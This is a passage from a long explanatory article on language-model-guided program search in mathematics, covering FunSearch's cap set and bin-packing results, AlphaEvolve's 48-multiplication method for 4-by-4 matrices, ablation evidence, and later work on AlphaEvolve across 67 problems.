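The choice in step 2 uses the exponential rule from the circle example, with a temperature that starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. On the cap set problem, where the score is the size of a set, a group whose sets are one point larger is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to supply a parent at a temperature of 0.1. FunSearch stores its weaker candidates, but each island should almost never return to them on this problem. The search behaves much like a hill climber that can still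 move among equally good programs.

The islands make up for some of this. Programs on one island don't compete with those on the others, so a poor line of development can continue for a while. Every four hours, the search empties the five islands with the lowest best scores and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives promising lines more time and spreads their discoveries, but it discards all the programs on the five emptied islands. The language model stays fixed, so improvements accumulate only in the archive.

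### A set of 512 points

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). Mathematicians had built it by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. Four of FunSearch's 140 runs reached 512 points. They started from the constant function and had no instructions on how to combine smaller sets.

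The winning function checks whether coordinates in mirrored positions are equal, which helped the researchers find a simple description of the set. The set consists of 128 points with no zeros, which the function ranked highest, 256 points with four non-zero coordinates and 128 points with five. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the construction resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible set in six dimensions, with 112 points. Much of this would have been hard to see in a list of the 512 points.

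The team also estimated the cost of repeating one of their experiments on admissible sets, a related problem. Generating about two million programs would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five servers, use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours, and cost $800 to $1,400, or roughly a twentieth of a cent per program. If the runs in eight dimensions cost about as much, and one in 35 succeeded, each 512-point set cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

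### The growth rate of cap sets

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions rises. Combining every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set in more dimensions, so a cap set of size s in n dimensions means that the maximum size grows by a factor of at least s^(1/n) per dimension. The 512-point set in eight dimensions gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, so it did not improve on the lower bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196, from the Hill cap.

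FunSearch used a different method, based on admissible sets, to improve the bound on the growth rate. An admissible set is a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each entry in a string determines which of three small cap sets goes in one block of coordinates, and the rules for admissible sets ensure that the combined set contains no line. A larger admissible set gives a better bound. Previous work had reached 2.2180 using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical constraints.

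FunSearch first found a complete admissible set of 792 strings with 12 entries each, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers wanted to understand the function that generated this set, so they ran the search again from that function, with a small penalty for strings that had high priority but weren't in the set. The new function was longer but made the pattern clearer. It treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged.

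The researchers then rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only sets with this symmetry. This left seven patterns for each group of three entries, which cut the number of possible building blocks for strings of 24 entries from about 282 billion to 5.8 million. With the new skeleton, FunSearch found a complete set of strings with 15 entries, and then a partial set of 237,984 strings with 24 entries. The partial set raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This increase compounds, multiplying the guaranteed size by about 2.7 over every 1,000 dimensions.

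The first discovery led to the later ones because people read the program, recognised a symmetry and changed the search to use it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch found the complete set with 15 entries in two of five runs with the symmetry, but did not find it without the symmetry. The researchers therefore made the most important progress towards this record between runs, and the archive did not pass the first discovery on to the later searches.

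Later results have improved on this bound. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) and Lu's *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) trace these improvements, one of which, reported in *X-evolve* (2025), also came from a language-model search.

| Growth rate at least | Origin |
|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell, with a SAT solver |
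| 2.2184 | FunSearch, strings of 12 entries |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric sets, 15 entries |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric sets, 24 entries |
| 2.2203 | *X-evolve*, strings of 27 entries |
| 2.2217 | Naslund |
| 2.2292 | Lu |

*X-evolve* also used admissible sets, needed more than 1.2 million strings, and raised FunSearch's lower bound on the growth rate by 0.0001. Lu changed the construction, allowing the small building blocks to contain lines and preventing lines only in the combined set. Lu's proof raised FunSearch's bound by 0.0090, about four times FunSearch's improvement over Tyrrell's. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that no finite cap set reaches the true growth rate by simple products. The rate is still far from settled, since the best upper bound is about 2.755.

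### Which parts of FunSearch mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed one component at a time and tried again to find the complete symmetric set with 15 entries, which contains 3,003 strings. They ran each version five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
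| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, always the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton for the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Google's Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutation instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The version without evolution is the most direct test of whether the gains come from building on earlier candidates. It used independent sampling, in which the model saw the same starting prompt every time and the researchers kept the best result. The number of successful runs alone is weak evidence, because a method that succeeds 40 percent of the time would still fail in all five runs about 8 percent of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence. It fell most when the team removed evolution or the skeleton, so on this problem, with a 2023 model, building on earlier candidates clearly worked better than starting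 afresh each time.

Random mutation did better than the team had expected. They designed the mutations by hand and kept adding operations so that the search could, in principle, reproduce FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 strings of the complete set. But the largest set, at about 2,760 strings, was over 90 percent of the complete size, and the skeleton and evolutionary search produced it without a language model. Using a language model closed the remaining gap and saved the researchers from designing mutations for each problem.

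The researchers also tried to find complete admissible sets with a SAT solver, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra constraints, the solver found sets with strings of up to 9 entries, and FunSearch found sets with strings of up to 12. The solver reached 11 with constraints that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, while FunSearch reached 15 with the symmetry it had revealed.

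### Packing bins

FunSearch's other main test was online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The standard rules are first fit, which chooses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that ranks the bins.

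The researchers trained it on two kinds of simulated items. The first had sizes drawn evenly between 20 and 100 and went into bins of capacity 150. The second had sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in studies of scheduling, and went into bins of capacity 100. The results show how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

| Test items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
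|---|---|---|---|
| Even sizes, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even sizes, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The rule for even sizes avoids gaps that no item can fill. Since no item is smaller than 20, a bin with 15 units left cannot hold another. The rule puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would remain. Otherwise it uses a bin where more than 21 would remain, and an empty bin always qualifies.

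Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, had to analyse the code to arrive at this description. FunSearch's version is a chain of 11 conditions, about half of which have no effect. The rule for Weibull items is even harder to understand. It subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin in the list from each bin's score, and they needed several sets of experiments to find out what that does. They conclude that even experts can fail to understand a program whose individual lines are readable.

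Herrmann and Pallez also replaced the evolved rules with a simpler one that has two adjustable thresholds. It uses best fit when the remaining gap would be small enough, and otherwise uses first fit among bins where the gap would be large enough. This rule performs better and works for more kinds of items. Best fit was a weak baseline because it ignores the known range of item sizes. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on either version of the problem, so FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on problems that specialists had not yet tried to solve.

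The evaluator could not have revealed this, because it measured the number of bins used on simulated items, and the test sets came from the same distributions as the training sets. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) raises the same concern about later systems that evolve bin-packing rules, and Herrmann and Pallez report that benchmarking has since shown that many such rules work poorly outside a narrow range of problems. Even within its own range, FunSearch's rule for uniformly distributed sizes performs worse than best fit when there are fewer than about 90 items. The rule was still useful, because Herrmann and Pallez derived their simpler rule by studying it.

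### Why search over programs

FunSearch is short for searching in the function space, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard as the key to its success on large problems. The admissible set of 237,984 strings has more than 5.7 million entries, but the function that generates it has fewer than 20 lines. Editing one line of the function can change all the entries in a common pattern, whereas a search that edits the strings directly must get millions of entries right.

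This favours regular objects, since they have short descriptions. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and FunSearch favours objects with low complexity in two ways. It selects shorter programs as parents more often, and its language model was trained on human code, which tends to be orderly. The 12-entry admissible sets show how strong this bias is. Fewer than 1 percent of the complete sets have the rotational symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. If the three sets had been picked at random from all complete sets, the chance that all were symmetric would be less than one in a million.

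Georgiev and colleagues add that many different programs can produce the same object, so a search among programs may have several ways to reach a single best solution. Their example is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which connects 50 points as densely as possible without any cycles of three or four steps. A list of its connections looks complicated, but a short program can generate it.

The advantage disappears when the best object has no short description. A good layout of 26 circles may have no simpler description than its 78 numbers, and a program that outputs it directly is then no shorter than the list. The preference for regularity can also exclude better answers. After the researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric admissible sets, it could not find irregular ones, even if they were larger. For irregular objects, it makes more sense to evolve a program that searches for the object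 than one that describes it.

FunSearch also required people to write a good skeleton and isolate the one function worth changing, which is not possible for every problem. Later systems, beginning with AlphaEvolve, dropped that requirement by letting stronger models edit whole files.

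## AlphaEvolve and faster matrix multiplication, 2025

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, about a year and a half after FunSearch. Its best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, whereas Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The program that found the procedure came from a simple one through 15 successive edits, so the result is also evidence about how much accumulating edits helps.

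### Marked code and an evaluation function

To set up a search, the user writes a program and puts special comments around the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The code outside these blocks stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton, but one file can contain several blocks, each with many functions. The first version must run, though its functions can just return a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, a function named "evaluate".

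The user also decides whether to evolve the object itself, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues evolved a search program.

### Prompts and edits

Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve's prompts with code that trains a neural network to recognise images. The prompt includes an earlier network with an accuracy of 79.6 percent, the current one, at 86.2 percent, and a request for a new idea. The model generates a statement that the current network is too small, raises its number of blocks from three to six, and changes the optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training.

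Users can add equations, instructions or whole research papers to the prompt, along with the results of running the parent program. They can also list alternative wordings, and the system picks among them at random to make the proposals more varied. The language model can also write instructions for later prompts. The system keeps these instructions in a separate archive and evolves them alongside the programs.

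The model outputs one or more search-and-replace edits, so it does not have to repeat the unchanged code in a file of several hundred lines. For very short code, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, the user can request the whole block instead.

AlphaEvolve uses two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of the suggestions, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally makes a better one. The combination is meant to provide some of both speed and quality, whereas FunSearch favored speed.

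### Tests, scores and the archive

AlphaEvolve tests each new candidate program on a small scale before moving on to increasingly difficult tests. Dropping weak candidates early saves computation, but it may discard a program that would do well only on the harder tests.

Slow evaluations also limit how many successive improvements the system can make in a given time. Each edit can't be made until its parent has been scored, so if an evaluation takes ten hours, 15 successive edits take at least 150 hours, even if the system tests other candidates in parallel. AlphaEvolve therefore splits individual evaluations across many machines where it can.

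The evaluator can return several scores, and Novikov and colleagues find that this often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, so a prompt that mixes them leads the model to more varied proposals. If they are right, using several scores preserves intermediate programs that could lead to better ones and that a search using a single score would miss.

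The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and FunSearch's islands to bring earlier ideas back into later prompts. Novikov and colleagues do not specify which features distinguish kinds of programs, or how the system selects parent programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), by engineers who used the system to speed up encryption software, mentions program length and code complexity as examples of such features. It also describes an archive that accepts only correct, high-ranking programs. Such an archive could easily lose a low-scoring program that might have led to better ones, unless that program was unusually short, long or complicated.

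### Changes since FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the typical behaviour of the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Better results from stronger ones |
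| Time per evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also instructions, background and results |
| Scores | One | Several |

AlphaEvolve needs roughly a thousandth of the samples. But all six things changed together, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the reduction comes from stronger models and how much from a better search strategy.

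### Why one multiplication matters

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The usual method for multiplying a 2-by-2 matrix A by another, B, combines the rows of A with the columns of B. For example, the top right entry of the result C is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in total. Strassen found a method that needs only seven, shown here in the notation of *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026).

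| Product | Add to | Subtract from |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁, c₂₂ | |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₂₁ | c₂₂ |
| p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₁₂, c₂₂ | |
| p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₁₁, c₂₁ | |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | c₁₂ | c₁₁ |
| p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | c₂₂ | |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ | |

For example, the entry c₁₂ is p₃ + p₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

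Strassen's method is not worthwhile for 2-by-2 matrices of numbers, because it saves one multiplication but requires many more additions. It becomes useful when applied recursively to larger matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are 2-by-2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas still hold for blocks. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices then takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. For n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, instead of n³. The extra additions matter less because adding two large blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

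A 4-by-4 method with 48 multiplications lowers the exponent to log₄ 48, or about 2.7925. With five levels of recursion, it multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices using about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they rely on ab equaling ba, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrix blocks, so they don't work recursively.

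### Multiplication as a three-dimensional array

Researchers turn the search for such methods into a numerical problem by writing matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional array, or tensor. For 2-by-2 matrices, the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of the entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get the entry of C, and 0 otherwise. For example, the cell for a₁₁, b₁₂ and c₁₂ contains 1. Eight cells contain 1, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

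A simple array, which mathematicians call a rank-one term, comes from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and its cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. Every rank-one term corresponds to a single multiplication. The list u gives the combination of entries from A, v gives the combination from B, and w gives the entries of C that receive the product. For Strassen's p₃, with the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the lists are:

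- u = (1, 0, 0, 0), for a₁₁
- v = (0, 1, 0, −1), for b₁₂ − b₂₂
- w = (0, 1, 0, 1), for c₁₂ and c₂₂

This term fills four cells. Only the cell for a₁₁, b₁₂ and c₁₂ should contain a 1 in the end, and the terms for p₁, p₅ and p₆ cancel the other three. Strassen's method works because its seven terms add up to the right array.

Finding a faster method therefore means splitting the array into fewer rank-one terms. For 4-by-4 matrices, the array has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain a 1. A method with 48 multiplications has 48 terms, each with three lists of 16 numbers, so the search has to find 2,304 numbers that satisfy 4,096 equations at once. Each equation is a sum of products of three unknowns, which makes the system very hard to solve. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, mathematicians don't know the smallest possible number of terms.

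### The program that searched for the terms

Novikov and colleagues started from a standard method. It fills the lists with random numbers, adds up the terms, and measures the loss, which is the total squared difference between the sum and the correct array. An optimiser named Adam then repeatedly nudges all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss reaches zero, the terms form a valid multiplication method.

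The search has two levels, in which the optimiser adjusts the numbers and AlphaEvolve rewrites the program that contains the optimiser. To score a candidate program, the evaluator runs it on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it records the fewest terms the program reached and the share of starting points that reached that number.

The second measure lets the search improve gradually. There is no intermediate step between 49 terms and 48, so a score that counted only terms would stay flat for long stretches. With the share included, a program that reaches 49 terms from half of its starting points scores higher than one that does so from a tenth, and it can become a parent before any program has reached 48.

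### Fifteen mutations

Novikov and colleagues print the differences between the starting program and the evolved program that found the 48-term method. The evolved program is 150 lines longer. The changes fall into a few groups, and the purposes given here come mostly from the language model's comments in the code.

**Optimiser and starting values.** The new program replaces Adam with AdamW, a version that also pulls all the numbers slightly towards zero. It starts from much smaller random values to favour solutions with few terms.

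After each step, the program adds small random amounts to the numbers, which can help the optimiser escape a local optimum. Part of this noise falls to zero by the end. The program also blurs the target array a little and sometimes replaces some of the numbers with random ones before it computes the loss, so the solution can't depend too closely on any one of them.

**Limits on size.** When a number exceeds a threshold, the excess is cut to a tenth. The threshold falls gradually for 1,000 steps, rises back over the next 1,000, and repeats the cycle. A separate penalty discourages large values throughout.

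New terms in the loss penalise numbers that are far from a whole or half number. Their weight starts at zero and grows during the optimisation, so the optimiser can first look for a rough solution and then round it.

**Settings.** The starting program tried a range of values for two settings, and the evolved one does so for 13.

Most of these are familiar tricks from training neural networks, so they were probably in the language model's training data. The hard part was finding a combination that worked on this problem. If one in 100 attempts produced a useful edit, accumulating 15 useful edits would take about 1,500 attempts, which fits a search that needs only thousands of samples. The match is rough because a single edit can introduce several tricks.

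Some of the 15 edits in the chain may have been unnecessary. Many of the mutations that Lenski and colleagues traced in digital organisms made no difference to fitness, and that team could reverse a mutation to test its effect. Novikov and colleagues do not report the score after each edit or any test that undoes the edits one at a time. The ranges for nine of the 11 new settings begin at zero, so some of the additions may have been almost inactive when the program found its best result. One of the rounding penalties also has a loophole, because it applies only to whichever part of a complex number is closer to a half number.

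The record depends on complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i² = −1. The starting program already used them, so the search did not introduce them.

### From nearly right to exact

An optimiser that works with decimals never reaches a loss of exactly zero. It might find a term with the entries 0.998, 1.003 and −0.501, whose product is −0.5015 instead of the correct −0.5. A multiplication method built from such numbers gives slightly wrong answers, and recursion can magnify the errors. A worse problem is that some arrays have no exact solution with a given number of terms but can be approximated as closely as one likes with that many, by letting the entries grow without limit. A tiny loss therefore does not prove that an exact method exists.

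The evaluator gets around this by rounding every entry to the nearest whole or half number. In the example, the three entries become 1, 1 and −0.5, and their product is exactly −0.5. If the rounded terms add up to the correct array, the method is exact. Doubling all the entries removes the fractions, so anyone can check the result with whole-number arithmetic. The sum must then equal 8 in 64 of the cells and 0 in the other 4,032.

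Novikov and colleagues also wrote in the prompt, in ordinary language, that they wanted nearly whole numbers. The model appears to have added the penalties on other values in response, so this step started with a hint from people.

### Results for 54 matrix sizes

The researchers tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best number of multiplications they knew of in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. Some examples:

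| Matrices | Best known to Novikov and colleagues | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 times 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×3 times 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |
| 4×4 times 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 times 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

For some sizes the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4-by-4 result came from a simple starting program. Beyond 5-by-5 matrices, the evolved programs often ran out of memory. The other shortfall, 108 multiplications against 104, may have a different cause. The 104-multiplication method uses the square root of 161, and Moran and colleagues prove that no equivalent version of it uses only fractions. The evaluator, which rounds to whole and half numbers, would probably never have accepted it.

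*Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) had already reported a 48-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices, so the announcement was wrong to present AlphaEvolve's as the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years. The paper also gives 32 multiplications for the 2×4 by 4×5 case, another of the 14 improvements. Kaporin used symmetries of the array to reduce the number of unknowns several-fold, then solved the remaining equations numerically, without a language model.

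AlphaEvolve's method still differs from Kaporin's. Moran and colleagues prove that no change of coordinates turns Kaporin's method into one that uses only real numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a change of coordinates that does this for AlphaEvolve's method. So the evolutionary search produced a new method, but a mathematician could reach the same number of multiplications with a different one.

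### Runs without evolution

Novikov and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaEvolve contributed by removing the parts one at a time. They tested this on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Version | What changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The prompt always contains the initial program | Both |
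| No context | The prompt gives no background on the problem | Both |
| No evolved prompts | The model writes no instructions for later prompts | Matrices |
| Loss function only | The rest of the file stays fixed | Matrices |
| Small model only | One small model makes all the proposals | Matrices |

Novikov and colleagues ran each version three times and averaged the scores over all the targets in a task. The full system did better than every reduced version, and they describe each part's contribution as significant. The loss-function test suggests that, among the 15 mutations, the changes to the optimiser, noise and settings helped too.

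The most important comparison is with the version without evolution, a form of independent sampling, which did worse than the full system on both tasks. FunSearch, which used a much weaker model, had also done worse without evolution. Together, the two tests are fairly good evidence that building on earlier programs works better than returning to the first program every time.

These results don't show that the search needs a varied archive. Always returning to the initial program removes the improved code, the scores that indicate which ideas worked, and the variety of other programs in the prompt, all together. A hill climber, which changes only the best program so far, would keep the first two but discard any lower-scoring program, even one that could lead to a better one later. Novikov and colleagues did not include a hill climber in their comparison, but researchers elsewhere began running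 such tests in 2026.

Three runs per version is also very few. If the two versions were equally good, all three runs of the full system would still beat all three runs without evolution on a given target one time in 20. Averaging over many targets makes the result more reliable, but the full system had already done well on both tasks.

The evidence on scaling is even weaker. Novikov and colleagues argue that feedback from an evaluator lets a search make good use of much more computing than repeated sampling can. But their graphs plot scores against the fraction of the computing budget used, without giving its absolute size, so they do not show whether a budget ten times larger would have widened the gap between the versions or closed it.

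### Where the records stand

For 4-by-4 matrices, the record is still 48 multiplications in any number system where one can divide by 2, according to the University of Lille's online catalogue of multiplication methods. In the system whose only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, dividing by 2 is impossible, and the record is 47, which DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found in 2022. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 or fewer multiplications over the complex numbers as an open problem.

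Most progress since 2025 has been in making the 48-multiplication method usable. The original version used complex numbers, which take more work to multiply than real ones, and this would have cancelled the gain for most users. To remove the complex numbers, Dumas and colleagues studied the method's structure and found that its 48 terms form two families, of 16 and 32. Symmetries generate each family from a single term, so the researchers only needed a change of coordinates that removed i from those two terms and from the symmetries.

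AlphaEvolve's evaluator counted multiplications and ignored everything else. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 additions and other cheap operations for each 4-by-4 product. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced this to 204, while Strassen's approach needs only 156. Applied recursively, the two methods take about this many operations for matrices with n rows:

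- 48 multiplications: 7.375 × n^2.7925
- 49 multiplications: 5.727 × n^2.8074

The algorithm with the smaller exponent needs fewer operations only when n exceeds about 24 million. With the 315 operations of 2025, n would have had to exceed 10¹⁸. Converting the matrices to another form before the recursion begins lowers the two constants to 5.667 and 5, and the threshold to about 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion. These figures count arithmetic operations and are of little use for predicting speed on real chips, where moving data also takes time.

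Other methods have long achieved far smaller exponents, but their constants are so large that they are faster only for astronomically large matrices. Before autumn 2026 the best exponent was about 2.3713. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains a method from OpenAI that lowers it to 2.25. In November OpenAI claimed in a preprint that no method can do better, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked only part of the proof. If the proof is correct, it rules out 4-by-4 methods with 22 or fewer multiplications, because applying one recursively would give an exponent below 2.25. It would not rule out 47, so the fewest multiplications needed for 4-by-4 matrices would still be unknown.

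For 3-by-3 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the 23 multiplications that Julian Laderman had reached in 1976. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) collects many different methods that use 23 multiplications. Many of them came from flip graphs, a technique that makes small changes to a method that already works. Suppose two products share the factor a, with a × b going into one output and a × d into another. The technique can replace a × b with a × (b + d) in the first output, then subtract a × d from that output. The answer and the number of products stay the same, but the new products may share factors with others, and eventually two may merge into one.

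A random walk of this kind can run out of moves. When it does, the search can add a product, which makes the method worse but creates new shared factors, and later merges can then remove more products than were added. The worse method is a stepping stone in the strict sense, because the score has to fall before it can improve. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026), which used flip graphs to find new methods for other sizes, reports that methods with 60 to 120 pairs of shared factors almost always kept improving, while some with few pairs could not be improved in any attempt. This may be partly because methods with many pairs were usually further from the record and had more room to improve. Even so, the number of pairs helps identify which weak candidates are worth keeping, which can't be judged from the number of multiplications alone.

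## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and what followed, 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, published results from trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. This was a broader test than matrix multiplication alone, which could happen to suit this kind of search. They included the failures in their results.

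Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Mathematicians had already proved that some of the known results were the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could only match those. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a team member, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of these fields, needed a day or two.

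### Search mode

When the team only needed a good construction, they used a "search mode" in which each evolved program had a fixed amount of time to improve on the best construction so far. If it succeeded, later programs started from the improved construction.

Early in a run, programs that search broadly may do best, while later ones make small, specialised refinements. The final construction often comes from a chain of programs, each improving on the previous one's result. This is the clearest case of accumulation in any of the language-model searches so far, because in search mode the construction itself passes from program to program. FunSearch's programs built each cap set from scratch, and the matrix programs started from random numbers.

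Only the best construction passes on, as in hill climbing, but a single step can go through worse constructions to reach a better one. For example, a program that receives the two-by-two grid of circles can shrink two of them, enlarge the other two and return the layout that scores 1.005 within its time limit. The evaluator never sees the intermediate layout, which would score 0.92, so the archive doesn't need to keep it.

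With this method, the last program in the chain may do badly if it starts from scratch, and a later program can outscore an earlier one just because it inherited a better construction. The team could study the final objects but learned little from the programs.

One of the largest gains came on a problem about convolution, which slides a mirrored copy of a function across the original and records the overlap at each position. The goal is to make the result as close as possible to a flat-topped block, which would score 1. The record was 0.88922, and a quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised it to 0.8962. Two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with gradient methods, which follow the slope of the score. This led Georgiev and colleagues to run AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours its programs were also using gradient methods, and several hours later they reached 0.961 with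 a function made of 50,000 steps.

This shows that a longer run can keep producing improvements, but not how much of the gain came from inheriting constructions. The team's controlled experiments varied the number of threads and the choice of language model, but did not compare search mode with runs in which every program started from scratch.

### More threads and cheaper models

The thread experiments used another convolution problem, which is quick to score. The team ran 100 experiments with two parallel threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty, so each setting had 200 threads. The results were noisy, but experiments with twenty threads beat the published bound much sooner than those with two. They also made more model calls to do so.

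A likely reason is that each improvement builds on the previous one. Threads share their best constructions, but when one thread finds an improvement, the others are still working from the old construction. If a record takes ten successive improvements, twenty threads shorten the wait for each, but none can work on the tenth until one has found the ninth. On this evidence, running threads in parallel accumulates improvements faster but wastes some calls.

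On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, based on 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one. The gap tends to be wider on harder problems. The team also noticed that experiments with only expensive models sometimes did worse than ones that occasionally used a cheaper model, and suggested that the weaker model's ideas add variety. They give no run counts for this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that variety helps.

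### Generalizer mode

A record for one size gives little information about other sizes. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over a range of sizes. The program may solve small cases by brute force at first. The prompt then includes the resulting constructions so that the language model might spot a pattern that extends to all n. This worked better when the prompt included only solutions for small n.

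The problem sizes used to score programs determine what they evolve to do. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The answer is 2,112, and for any n-by-n grid where n is a perfect square, it is n + 2√n − 3. The team scored programs only on grids where n is a perfect square, and AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of those. One such program was only sometimes optimal on other grids, because they did not count toward its score.

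### From a program to a proof

Generalizer mode did best on Kakeya sets over finite fields. The points in this problem have d coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. With d = 2 and p = 3, there are nine points and four directions. Removing any two points leaves a full line in each direction, but removing any three breaks every line in at least one direction, so the smallest Kakeya set has seven points.

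The evaluator built each program's sets for many large primes and averaged their sizes, after adjusting for the size of the space. In three dimensions, one program produced sets with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points. The gain was slight, because the best published construction had the same two leading terms plus an unspecified error term of order at most p.

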